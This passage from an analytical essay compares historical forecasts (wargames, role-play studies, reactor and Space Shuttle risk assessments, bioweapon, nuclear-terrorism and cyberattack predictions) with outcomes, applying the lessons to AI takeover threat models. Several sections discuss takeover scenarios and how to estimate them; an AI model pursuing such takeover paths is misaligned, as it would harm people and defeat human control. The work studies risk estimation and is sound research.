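This defence is reasonable, but it limits what the index can be used for. A government that wants to predict how many people will die in the next epidemic needs to know whether the plans will be used, which the index did not measure. Threat models for AI can have the same gap. A company may have a good procedure for shutting down a dangerous system but hesitate to use it, or it may have no procedure and improvise well.

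### Role-play forecasts of real conflicts

None of these cases shows how well people would have done without the exercise. The main controlled evidence comes from the forecasting researchers Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong, who tested whether acting out a conflict helps people predict its outcome. They wrote short, disguised descriptions of real conflicts, such as artists occupying a museum to demand money from the government, and listed a few possible outcomes for each. Some participants picked the outcome they thought most likely. Others played assigned roles, such as artist or government official, and negotiated until they reached a decision, which counted as their forecast.

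Green published these average results for six conflicts in 2002:

| Method | Number of forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided judgment | 207 | 28% |
| Game theorists | 99 | 37% |
| Role-play | 158 | 64% |

In 2007 Green and Armstrong reported that experts were little better than novices at forecasting eight conflicts with unaided judgment, and that neither group did much better than guessing. They also asked some novices to imagine 100 similar situations and say how many would end in each way, but this didn't help. Asking for frequencies reduces the conjunction fallacy, but it seems to help little when forecasters don't know how the parties will react to each other.

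A third study, from 2011, suggests that the interaction matters most. Participants who only thought carefully about each party's position were right 31% to 33% of the time on nine conflicts, compared with 28% for guessing. Groups of students who acted out the same conflicts were right 60% of the time. Thinking through an enemy's position may therefore be a poor substitute for having someone play the enemy.

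Critics doubted that the first study was a fair test of game theory, since a theorist could answer without building a formal model. Nine conflicts is also a small sample, even with many participants, because groups who read the same description tend to make the same mistakes. The researchers knew how each conflict had ended when they wrote the descriptions and might have unintentionally given hints. They were also testing a method they recommended, and there has been little independent replication.

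The list of possible outcomes is a bigger problem for threat models. Participants chose from a list that included the correct answer, but someone writing a takeover scenario has no list that is certain to contain what will really happen. The role-players were also playing other people. Students can probably guess how an angry artist would react to a poor offer, but it is much less clear that they could guess what a highly capable AI system would do. Role-play is therefore more likely to help with the human side of a takeover scenario, such as whether governments would cooperate or a company would shut its system down.

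### Whether prediction is the right test

Many professional wargamers say that nobody should judge games by their predictions. Rubel partly agrees. He says that war depends on thousands of small accidents, so a game "can never be truly predictive" and can at most indicate what might happen and which causes might lead to which effects. But he also says that officers need to know which decisions are likely to work in a future war, and that this knowledge is predictive to some extent. In his view, a game may be useful even if it gets the winner wrong, provided it doesn't teach false causes and effects.

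*Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017), the report of a working group of experienced wargamers, defines a game as valid if its aims are suited to a game, the players follow the design, the reporting is honest and complete, and the sponsor accepts the game as valid. A game has utility if people act on it in a way that observably affects national security and if the participants gain from it. Neither definition mentions prediction. The group calls the definitions necessary but insufficient, and notes that utility can be negative.

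These definitions of validity and utility are certainly insufficient for a threat model. A game could meet every condition for validity and still be wrong about the danger if everyone involved shared the same false belief. Sigma II-64 was right about the main obstacle, but it would have little utility under these definitions because officials didn't act on it.

The group's advice on deception is more helpful. It lists three risk factors present in nearly all cases of scientific fraud: the researchers think they already know the answer, they are under career pressure, and nobody expects their results to be exactly reproducible. All three are common in wargaming, and probably among people who write AI takeover scenarios too. The group recommends that a game's sponsor play the enemy, and never umpire or play the friendly side. It also wants the friendly side to have a real chance of losing.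 For a game about AI takeover, the equivalent would be to let people who believe in the threat play the defenders, and to make sure the AI side can lose.

Murphy (2017) goes further in *Wargames & the Scientific Method*, arguing that games can test hypotheses as well as suggest them. One obstacle is that organisers run most games only once. Rubel describes a training game in which a small fleet crushed a larger one because the small fleet's player rolled a one or a two on a ten-sided die five times running. The chance of this was about 3 in 10,000, but the officers saw no other outcome. Repeating a game would show which results depend on luck, but any error in the rules would affect every repetition. Curry wants researchers to look for such errors by comparing a large sample of old games with the events that followed.

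## Engineering risk estimates compared with accident records

Unlike wargamers, who seldom put a probability on what they find, engineers do estimate probabilities, and some of their estimates are now old enough to compare with decades of accidents. Their main method is probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the chance of an accident by splitting it into component failures and combining their probabilities. Engineers have often used it to find the right weak spots in a design, but its estimates of total risk have been much less dependable.

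### From a broken pipe to a melted core

The fuel in a nuclear reactor goes on producing heat after the reactor shuts down, so it melts if nothing cools it. When American engineers first estimated how likely this was, it had never happened at a large water-cooled power plant. But they had seen plenty of pumps and valves fail. An invented example shows how they could get from one to the other:

1. Pick an initiating event. Suppose a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation.
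2. Draw an event tree, which follows what happens next and branches wherever a safety system could work or fail. Here there are two backup pumps, and either one can cool the fuel, so it melts only if both fail.
3. For each safety system, draw a fault tree, like the one for the car that would not start, to work back from the failure to its causes. Suppose a pump's motor fails 4 times in 1,000, its valve sticks 3 times in 1,000, and 3 times in 1,000 a worker has left the valve shut. The pump then fails about 1% of the time.
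4. Multiply the probabilities along each branch that ends in melted fuel, and add up those branches.

If the pumps fail independently, both fail 1 time in 10,000, and the chance of a melted core is 1 in 10 million per year.

That figure is probably far too low. The same worker may have serviced both pumps on the same day, following the same wrong instructions, and that one mistake could disable both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. If one pump failure in ten is of this kind, both pumps fail about 1.1 times in 1,000, and a melted core is eleven times as likely.

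| Chance of a melted core per year | Pumps fail independently | One failure in ten disables all pumps |
|---|---|---|
| Two pumps | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 925,000 |
| Three pumps | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 million |

A third pump cuts the risk by about 7%, because the pumps share some causes of failure. An owner who assumes that the pumps fail independently will think it cuts the risk by a factor of 100. Having a different person service each pump would be better than adding a third pump.

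### The Reactor Safety Study and its reviewers

*WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a history published by the US nuclear regulator, describes failed early attempts to estimate reactor risk. Statisticians at General Electric proposed the approach in 1953, but within eight months the company found that it couldn't get realistic figures, partly because its staff struggled to imagine every way a reactor could fail. In the 1960s a contractor put the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ per year. At the lower figure, a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before having one. Officials attributed the range to the difficulty of estimating common-cause failures.

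When the regulator considered trying again in the early 1970s, its adviser Stephen Hanauer asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?", according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The study went ahead, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published it in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*. Sixty people worked on it for three years, at a cost of about $4 million. They analysed two reactors in detail and applied the results to the 100 they expected to be running by about 1980. They estimated the chance of a core melting at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year), and thought this could be wrong by a factor of five either way. They also estimated that 100 plants were about as likely as a falling meteor to kill 1,000 people. They admitted that nobody could prove the list of accidents complete, but thought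 it unlikely that they had missed one that would change the total risk much.

Congressional critics pressed for a review, which a panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis carried out. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the method sound but much of the execution poor. Their harshest criticism concerned control rods, which shut a reactor down by sliding into its core. The study team was estimating the chance that three neighbouring rods would all fail. A single rod fails about 1 time in 10,000, so three independent rods would all fail 1 time in a trillion. If 1% of single failures had a cause that stopped every rod, the figure would be 1 in a million. The team took the geometric mean of the two, 1 in a billion. The arithmetic mean would have been about 1 in 2 million. The reviewers wrote that the arbitrariness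 "boggles the mind". They preferred later work based on actual experience. During a test in Germany, staff had found the entire shutdown system of an American-designed reactor out of order. That one failure in 659 reactor-years implied that such systems fail four to five times as often as the study had estimated.

In March 1975, while the team was finishing its work, a worker accidentally started a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. It burned for seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables, including 628 that mattered for safety, so supposedly independent systems failed together. The study had not treated fire as an important cause of accidents. Its final version put the chance that this fire would have melted the core at 1 in 300, but Lewis and colleagues thought the calculation misguided because it treated the loss of the last four relief valves as random, when they had run out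 of compressed air. They pointed out that the same formula would give a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next.

So the model had omitted or underweighted some real paths to a meltdown. But the study also generally gave no credit for operators' ability to prevent a meltdown by improvising with whatever equipment still worked, as they did at Browns Ferry. Lewis and colleagues therefore couldn't tell whether 1 in 20,000 was too high or too low. They were sure only that the uncertainty was larger than a factor of five.

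The reviewers still wanted the regulator to use the method more, mainly to compare accidents with each other. It had already proved useful for this. The study found that a check valve problem was the largest contributor to the risk at one of its two reactors, and by 1978 plants with the same problem had dealt with it. In January 1979 the regulator accepted the review and announced that it no longer considered the study's overall risk figure reliable, as its chairman told Congress (Hendrie, 1979).

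### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, the main pumps feeding the steam generators stopped at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The backup pumps delivered no water because of a maintenance error. A relief valve opened to let off pressure and then stuck open, so cooling water drained out of the reactor while the control panel indicated that the valve was closed. The operators misread the situation and shut off pumps they needed, and part of the core melted.

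The study had identified the main path to the accident. Most safety work before 1975 had been about large pipe breaks, but the team concluded that small leaks and human errors mattered more than people had thought. This conclusion was specific, in writing and prominent, so it meets most of the tests for a catch. Hardly anyone had acted on it, though, and six months before the accident Lewis and colleagues complained that the regulator's research and rules still didn't reflect the study's findings.

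According to Bartel, the team had not described operators turning off pumps they needed. The reactor it had analysed also had a different manufacturer and different steam generators from the one at Three Mile Island. But the team was right about the consequences. It had predicted that the most likely core-melt accident would kill nobody, and the containment building at Three Mile Island kept in almost all of the radioactive material.

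On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The backup generators started, but less than an hour later a tsunami flooded most of them, and three reactor cores melted. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study had identified a complete loss of power as an important path to an accident, and one of the two plants it analysed, Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, had much the same type of reactor. Even so, the American regulator didn't issue a rule on such power losses until 1988. The study underweighted the cause of the power loss at Fukushima because it concluded that earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk. Lewis and colleagues were unconvinced, and listed earthquakes and tsunamis among eight kinds of event that could disable several systems at once. The study also analysed accidents at one reactor at a time, while the staff at Fukushima had three overheating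 at the same time.

In 2008, engineers working for TEPCO, the owner of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres, far above the 5.7 metres that the plant could withstand. Managers asked for more research and built no new defences. The tsunami that hit the plant in 2011 was about 14 metres high.

Robert Budnitz, who sat on the Lewis panel, said in 2015 that the study had missed no important accident sequences. This is fair if the sequence is "the plant loses all power and the core melts", but not if the model has to include the wave that cut the power. The first description may be enough for an owner deciding how many hours of battery power to install, but an owner deciding whether to keep generators in a basement needs the second.

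### How many meltdowns to count

By the time of Fukushima, the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. At 1 in 20,000, we should expect 0.7 core-melt accidents in that time. There had been three, counting Chernobyl in 1986. If the estimate were right for every reactor in the world, bad luck alone would produce three or more about 4% of the time. The observed rate depends on what one counts:

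| What one counts, up to 2011 | Number | Reactor-years | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents worldwide | 3 | 14,500 | 1 in 4,800 |
| Accidents in the United States since the study | 1 | 3,700 (including earlier years) | 1 in 3,700 |
| Reactors whose cores melted (three at Fukushima) | 5 | 14,500 | 1 in 2,900 |
| The same, plus partial melting at Fermi 1 near Detroit (1966) and Saint-Laurent in France (1969 and 1980) | 8 | 14,500 | 1 in 1,800 |

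All four rates are 4 to 11 times the estimate. Only the first is within the study's range, which went up to 1 in 4,000. This suggests that the estimate was too low and its range too narrow.

Defenders of the estimate have reasonable objections. The study covered American water-cooled reactors, and Chernobyl was a Soviet design without a Western-style containment building. Owners also modified their plants after each accident, so the early years may overstate today's risk. Timing matters too, because a rate calculated just after an accident will be high. The world total has since passed 20,000 reactor-years without another core melting, which lowers the accident rate to roughly 1 in 7,000 reactor-years.

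Before there was much of an accident record, the American electricity industry defended the study more strongly. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study had most likely overstated the risk, and that any understatement was by a factor of less than 4. For core melting, that limit would mean a rate no higher than 1 in 5,000. The worldwide accident rate up to 2011 was almost exactly that, so the industry's upper limit was more accurate than its best estimate.

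### The Space Shuttle

NASA used fault trees in the 1960s but moved away from them because the resulting estimates were so uncertain. By the 1980s, its managers estimated the chance of losing a Space Shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight. After Challenger broke apart in January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight, the physicist Richard Feynman served on the official inquiry and wrote an appendix on the Shuttle's reliability. He noted that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. He found that working engineers put the chance nearer 1 in 100.

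*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the Challenger engineers had no large statistical trials and had to rely on judgment. Feynman, however, cited an estimated failure rate of about 1 in 25 for earlier solid-fuel rockets, based on 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights. He allowed that a mature rocket might fail half as often, and that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but he saw no basis for 1 in 100,000.

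NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times and lost two, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, a rate of 1 in 68. The chance of losing two or more was 39% if the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was right, and about 1 in a million if the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 was right. Two losses are too few to distinguish 1 in 100 from 1 in 50, but they are enough to rule out the managers' estimate.

NASA later used probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the chance of losing a Shuttle on the early flights, and put it at about 1 in 9 for each of the first nine and 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen. Those figures imply only a 6% chance of completing the first 25 flights without a loss. After many improvements, the estimated risk had fallen to about 1 in 90 by the last flights. Hindsight could have biased the retrospective estimates, since the analysts knew about both disasters and about many faults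 that engineers had found and fixed along the way, but that knowledge also made the estimates better informed. By these estimates, even the engineers had been too optimistic about the early Shuttle by a factor of about ten.

The method did produce one good warning. In 1990, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck analysed the tiles that protected the Shuttle from heat, and warned that insulation could fall off the external fuel tank and damage them. In 2003, a piece of that insulation broke a hole in Columbia's left wing, and the Shuttle disintegrated on its way home. The analysts had identified the cause, although the insulation hit a carbon panel on the front edge of the wing rather than a tile.

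### Using near misses to check a model

Insulation had come off the space shuttle's external tank on most of the flights for which there are photographs. Before the Challenger accident, hot gas had eroded the rubber rings in the shuttle's boosters, once by a third of their radius. Tests had shown that a ring would survive three times as much damage, so NASA officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all, so any erosion was a sign that something was wrong.

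Three Mile Island had a similar precursor in September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the operators turned off the emergency cooling pumps. The reactor was at low power, and they found the open valve in time. The President's Commission on the Three Mile Island accident found that the manufacturer and the regulator had disregarded this and other warnings that operators needed clearer instructions. Relief valves on that manufacturer's reactors had stuck open nine times before the accident.

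A precursor programme looks for such events systematically. Lewis and colleagues recommended one in 1978, and the regulator started it soon afterwards. Its staff review fault reports from every plant and estimate how likely the core was to melt, given what had already gone wrong. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* gives the example of an emergency cooling pump found to have been broken for some time. An analyst sets that pump's chance of failure to 100% in the event tree and recalculates the chance of a core melt.

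The staff can then add up the results. Suppose that in 1,000 reactor-years they find forty events that each left a 1 in 10,000 chance of a melted core, and two that each left a 1 in 100 chance. The total is 0.004 + 0.02, or 0.024 expected accidents, which is one in about 42,000 reactor-years. If the plants' own risk assessments put the rate at one in a million reactor-years, something is wrong with them, and the regulator can learn this before any core melts.

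The programme's first report, in 1982, covered events from 1969 to 1979 and estimated the chance of severe core damage at between about 1 in 600 and 1 in 220 per reactor-year, at least thirty times the 1975 estimate. The industry argued that this was far too high. The period included Three Mile Island, and with only a few hundred reactor-years in the sample, one accident was enough to give a rate of roughly that size.

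Near misses are only a partial check on a risk estimate. Engineers calculate the chance that a near miss would have gone on to melt the core with the same kind of event tree they used for the original estimate, so if they overestimate the reliability of the last barrier, near misses will look safer than they were. People also have to recognise near misses at other plants. In December 1999 a storm flooded part of the Blayais plant in France and knocked out safety equipment. The French operator strengthened flood defences at its plants, but TEPCO did not do enough at Fukushima.

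### Seven teams and one ammonia store

Comparing separate analyses of the same plant can reveal errors without waiting for an accident, because if two competent teams get very different answers, at least one must be wrong. The European Union's ASSURANCE project, which reported in 2002, had seven teams analyse an ammonia storage plant in Denmark.

The teams' estimates of how often the same accident would happen differed in some cases by a factor of about a thousand. They also disagreed about how far the gas would spread. These differences arose partly because the teams used different failure data and made different assumptions about how the plant worked. The teams that used probabilities still largely agreed on which accidents were the most important, but those that ranked accidents only by severity reached completely different conclusions.

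A regulator could therefore use almost any of the probabilistic analyses to decide which pipe to reinforce, but two teams could give opposite answers on whether houses may stand 500 metres away. The agreement on ranking is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the teams had similar training and could have overlooked the same thing.

The same comparison would take little work for AI. Several teams could independently estimate the probability of each step in one takeover threat model, and the spread would show how much an estimate depends on who makes it. Jackson and colleagues warn that classical risk assessment assumes people can list most failure modes in advance, which is much more reasonable for an ammonia tank than for an AI system.

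### When the analysis itself may be wrong

An engineer who calculates a risk of 1 in a billion is really giving the chance of disaster if the calculation is correct. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express the full risk as

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Here X is the disaster and A means that the argument behind the estimate is sound. P(X|A) is the published estimate, P(A) is the chance that the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is the chance of disaster if it isn't.

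NASA managers put the Shuttle's chance of failure at 1 in 100,000. Someone in 1985 might have been 90% sure that their reasoning was sound, and expected that if it wasn't, the Shuttle would fail about as often as a mature rocket, 1 time in 50. The chance that the managers were right contributes 0.9 × 0.00001, or 0.000009, to the overall risk, and the chance that they were wrong contributes 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.002. The total is about 1 in 500, two hundred times the managers' figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that they were wrong, so lowering their estimate to 1 in a trillion would barely change the total.

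Ord and colleagues use the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, as their test case because some people feared that it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. But if his argument had even a one in a million chance of being flawed, and disaster had a one in a million chance of happening if it was, the total would be 10⁻¹², which is still tiny but 10²⁸ times his figure. Physicists have made such mistakes. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb yielded 15 megatons. Its designers had expected about 6 because they wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would not contribute.

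The formula's weak point is P(X|not A), which is usually a guess. A machine can be safe even if the argument for its safety is flawed, and a critic who wants an alarming total can choose a high number. A second, independent argument helps justify a lower one. In the collider's case, cosmic rays have hit the Earth at higher energies than the collider's for billions of years without destroying it. If each of two arguments has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, both are flawed 1 time in a million. But arguments can share a cause of failure, as pumps can. If one flaw in ten lies in physics that both arguments rely on, both are flawed about 1 time in 10,000.

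The formula can also lower an estimate. Suppose the steps of a threat model multiply to a 50% chance of an AI takeover, and a reader thinks the reasoning is 60% likely to be sound and would put the chance at 5% if it isn't. The reader's total is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4, or 32%. Changing the 5% to 1% would only lower the total to about 30%, whereas in the Shuttle example the corresponding figure accounted for nearly all of the estimate. People who defend a very low estimate of any catastrophe therefore have to show that the risk would still be low if their main argument failed.

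## Predicted attacks compared with what attackers managed

Attackers look for the easiest route and drop plans that aren't working, so analysts can't estimate their chances from a table of failure rates, as they could for a pump. Analysts have nonetheless predicted catastrophic biological, nuclear and computer attacks for decades, and most of these have not happened. The attempts that people did make show some obstacles that forecasters left out. On 11 September 2001, however, attackers succeeded by a route that officials knew about and had mostly ignored.

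### Biological weapons and skills that nobody can write down

In 2008 an American commission predicted a terrorist attack, most likely with a biological weapon, by the end of 2013. No attack on the scale it feared took place. In *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, Adalja (2015) traces the prediction to the standard argument that dangerous organisms are easy to find in nature and that science has made it much easier to turn them into weapons. He had often made this argument in his own lectures.

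According to *Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012), people who make this argument overlook how hard it is to pass on and use knowledge. Much of the work depends on tacit knowledge, skill that people gain by doing a job and can't fully write down, so written instructions aren't enough. A weapons programme needs people with this skill, and managers who let them work together and teach each other. Secrecy makes both harder, because members can't speak freely to colleagues or ask outsiders for help.

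Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult, tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s. Some members had scientific training, and the police, who were wary of investigating a religious group, left them alone for years. The cult released the resulting material several times in and around Tokyo, but as far as anyone knows, nobody fell ill. Its leaders had valued loyalty above ability, kept teams apart and demanded quick results.

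The same cult killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995 with a chemical weapon. It had put a more capable scientist in charge of its chemical program and spent far more on it than on its biological one. An analyst who had correctly judged the obstacles to a biological attack could still have missed this attack by ignoring chemical weapons.

The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people on biological weapons over about two decades. When it moved production to a new plant in Kazakhstan, it had to send experienced staff as well as written instructions. The book *Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2014) calls the Soviet programme a "failed integration". After interviewing former American and Soviet weapons scientists, she concluded that such programmes rarely achieve what their sponsors expect, however much they spend.

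One reply is that a few failures are weak evidence about attackers with more money or better staff. If five similar groups each had a 45% chance of success, all five would still fail about 5% of the time, so five failures can't rule out a rate that high. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's case is stronger than a count of failures, because she explains why programmes failed and finds the same causes in large and small ones. But she judges state programmes by whether they produced the weapons the state wanted. A programme can fail that test and still be very dangerous, as when an accident at a Soviet military plant killed at least 66 people in 1979.

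An attacker may also have the skill already. The FBI concluded that an experienced scientist at a US Army laboratory had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Some scientists have questioned the evidence against him, but if the FBI was right, the need for tacit knowledge was no obstacle to this attacker. Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons* discusses whether AI will make biological weapons much easier to develop, and a laboratory trial published in 2026 tested part of that question.

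### Nuclear terrorism and the number of steps

Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, split an attack into a few large steps and gave each an illustrative probability:

1. Two groups are capable of trying, and each has a 30% chance of making an attempt in a given year, which gives 0.6 attempts a year.
2. A group tries to get a bomb or its material by outside theft, inside theft, the black market or a gift from a state. Averaged over these four routes, it succeeds 20% of the time.
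3. It turns what it has into a working bomb 40% of the time.
4. It delivers and detonates the bomb 70% of the time.

An attempt therefore succeeds with probability 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.7, or 5.6%. At 0.6 attempts a year, the chance of an attack is 3.4% a year and 29% over ten years. Bunn wrote that nobody can calculate the risk reliably, and invited readers to try their own numbers. Halving both the chance of getting the material and the chance of building the bomb lowers the ten-year figure to 8%. Adding an omitted obstacle that stops three in four attempts has the same effect.

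Michael Levi's book *On Nuclear Terrorism* (2007) put more emphasis on everything plotters have to get right. According to Potter's review, *Using Murphy's Law Against Nuclear Terrorists*, Levi argued that plotters must complete every stage, so even imperfect defences can help because stopping a plot at one stage is enough. Levi cited estimates that cocaine leaving South America had a 35–70% chance of reaching the United States. Drug smugglers can accept those odds because they can send another shipment, but a group with material for only one bomb may not want to take the risk. Potter liked the approach but thought Levi had largely ignored the thousands of small battlefield nuclear weapons in the Russian and American arsenals, which would mean his analysis omitted a possible path to an attack.

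Levi had assumed ten obstacles and an 80% chance of overcoming each. The political scientist John Mueller counted twenty and gave plotters an even chance at each, which makes success about a one in a million event. In a separate chapter published by the Cato Institute, he writes that plotters must, among other things, bribe insiders who don't betray them, move the material while security forces hunt for it, recruit skilled staff without alarming their families, and keep a workshop secret for months.

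| Steps and chance of passing each | Chance that one attempt succeeds |
|---|---|
| Bunn: three steps, at 20%, 40% and 70% | 5.6% |
| Levi: ten steps at 80% | 11% |
| Ten more steps at Levi's 80% | 1.2% |
| Mueller: twenty steps at 50% | 1 in a million |
| Mueller's twenty steps at 87% | 6% |

Twenty steps with an 87% chance each give nearly the same overall probability as Bunn's three. The number of steps matters because people don't raise the probability of each step enough when they divide a task more finely. An author can therefore make nearly any plot look impossible, even if every obstacle listed is real. Bunn gave building the bomb a 40% chance. Someone who splits that into finding staff, equipping a workshop, keeping it secret and doing the work should give each part about 80%, since 0.8⁴ is 41%. But 50% feels like a cautious guess for almost anything, and four parts at 50% come to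 only 6%.

Mueller's hurdles are also correlated, since a group skilled enough to steal the material will probably do better than average at the next hurdle. Plotters who fail at one hurdle can sometimes try again.

Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, report that expert estimates of the annual risk of an attack differ by up to nine orders of magnitude, from one in three billion to more than one in two. The range is this wide partly because neither of these two figures is an annual risk. The higher figure is from Graham Allison, who wrote in 2004 that an attack was more likely than not within a decade, as the Belfer Center records. A 50% chance over ten years is about 7% a year. The lower figure is the chance that a single attempt succeeds if plotters have a one in three chance of overcoming each of Mueller's twenty obstacles.

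Downes and Hobbs object more fundamentally that an event tree treats a terrorist group like a machine part. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell but terrorists took more hostages and attempted more assassinations. Downes and Hobbs think the probability that a group picks a certain route should be calculated from a model of its decisions, whereas Bunn had to guess it. They would use such models to find where experts disagree, and would stop trying to estimate the total probability of an attack.

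There has been no nuclear terrorist attack in the twenty years since Bunn published his example. The chance of no attack over that period was 50% on Bunn's figures, 25% at Allison's rate and almost 100% at Mueller's. The outcome was therefore about twice as likely on Mueller's estimate as on Bunn's, which is only weak evidence for Mueller's. Allison also made his forecast conditional on governments doing no more than they were doing in 2004, and they went on to spend billions of dollars securing nuclear material. But he had made a similar forecast in 1995 about the years up to 2000, and he should lose some credibility for repeating it with a later date.

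*More Nuclear Terrorism*, by Lewis, describes a debate in which Levi and Allison agreed that the exact probability hardly matters, because even a small chance of such a catastrophe deserves attention. This reasoning holds for estimates of 29% and 3%, but not for the whole range of estimates. Bunn put the damage from an attack at $4 trillion, so a 29% chance means an expected loss of more than $1 trillion a decade. If each of the same six attempts has Mueller's one-in-a-million chance of success, the expected loss is $24 million, less than the cost of guarding a few buildings.

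Bunn's model is more useful for choosing safeguards. He estimated that better security at vulnerable sites would cut the ten-year risk from 29% to 14%. If his estimate of attackers' chance of building a working bomb is ten times too high, the same measures still cut the risk by about half.

### The cyber Pearl Harbor

Americans have talked about an "electronic Pearl Harbor" since the early 1990s. In 2012 the defence secretary, Leon Panetta, warned that attackers could use computers to derail trains, contaminate water supplies and shut down power across large parts of the country. *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) recounts how officials and companies also acted out such attacks. In a 1996 scenario from the research organisation RAND, Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. Thirty years later Iran and the United States were at war, and Lawson judged cyberattacks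 the least effective of Iran's responses.

Russia's war on Ukraine was a fairer test, since Russian hackers had already cut off power to more than 200,000 Ukrainian customers for a few hours in 2015. Many analysts expected far worse cyberattacks when Russia invaded in February 2022. About an hour before the invasion, hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems, including some that Ukraine's forces relied on. They also wiped data from many government and company computers. In April, Ukrainian defenders stopped an attack on the power grid that officials said could have affected two million people. Ukraine's electricity, banks and internet mostly kept working until the missile and drone strikes, which had disabled almost half of the country's energy system by late 2022, according to its government.

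Analysts have offered several explanations:

- Ukraine had practised since 2015, and it had help from foreign governments and technology companies, so it could repair systems quickly.
- Sabotage takes months of preparation, and Russian leaders expected a short war and told few people about it.
- A missile destroys a power station more reliably than software does, and the damage lasts longer.
- Hackers face a trade-off. The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argues that they can gain speed, force or control over an operation only by losing some of the others. In 2017 Russian malware aimed at Ukraine spread around the world and also hit Russian companies.

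In April 2022, two NATO officials, David Cattler and Daniel Black, called the missing cyberwar a myth. They argued that Russia had launched cyberattacks on an unprecedented scale and that outsiders had missed them because the effects were hard to see. Microsoft also reported that hackers and missile crews seemed to have struck some of the same targets. Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment reviewed the evidence at the end of that year and found little sign that the cyberattacks had mattered much militarily after the first days.

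Later events partly supported the critics. The security firm Mandiant revealed in 2023 that Russian hackers had caused a power cut in Ukraine during missile strikes in October 2022. In December 2023 an attack knocked out the country's largest mobile network, with some 24 million customers, for days. Ukrainian investigators said the hackers had been inside its systems since at least May, so this attack also shows how much preparation such sabotage took.

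### Rehearsing the day after an AI catastrophe

In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other organisations signed an open letter about AI cyberattacks (Sabin, 2026, *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats*). Two months later, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately rehearsing the aftermath of a catastrophe. The executives thought the most likely catastrophe was a cyberattack that shuts down banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Curi they expected a major event within six to twelve months. OpenAI said it uses a range of scenarios and doesn't treat them as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment.

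The exercises start after the attack and are mostly about politics. The planners assume that Democrats will move quickly to shut AI down. The companies are trying to educate members of Congress before that happens, because they want to influence the laws that politicians pass after a disaster.

Lawson thinks the companies are repeating a pattern from thirty years of cybersecurity debate, in which experts call a catastrophe inevitable, assume the public will panic, and use the fear to win the policies they want. Journalists then treat the exercise itself as evidence of the danger. He argued in an earlier article that such "cyber-doom" stories are unrealistic and encourage harmful policies. He accepts that emergency planning is worthwhile but compares these exercises to marketing.

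He is right that the exercises are not evidence that an attack is coming, because they assume the attack, just as the British war game of 1905 assumed a German invasion of Belgium. But a motive to exaggerate doesn't make a warning false, and a company that expected a disaster would also prepare for the politics. The insiders' forecast is easier to check because it expires in October 2027. To make it fully falsifiable, the insiders would have to say how many people must lose power or banking, and for how long, before an event counts as major.

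Lawson's history is also a record of human hackers, and their difficulties may not apply to attackers who use AI.

### The path that officials gave little weight

Before September 2001, several people had written about using an airliner as a weapon. Hijackers who seized a French plane in 1994 apparently meant to crash it in Paris. In 1999 a report for the US government suggested that al-Qaeda suicide bombers might crash a plane into the Pentagon or the White House. In 2001 the Federal Aviation Administration told airlines that a hijacker might want to die in a spectacular explosion, but added that it had no indication any group was considering this.

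These warnings were specific enough to count as a partial catch, but hardly anyone took them seriously or acted on them. The 9/11 Commission found that the CIA's Counterterrorist Center had never analysed the method from the enemy's perspective or listed signs to look for. The commission suggested that one such sign would have been suspected terrorists learning to fly large jets. An FBI agent in Phoenix had reported suspicious flight students in July 2001, and agents in Minnesota arrested another in August.

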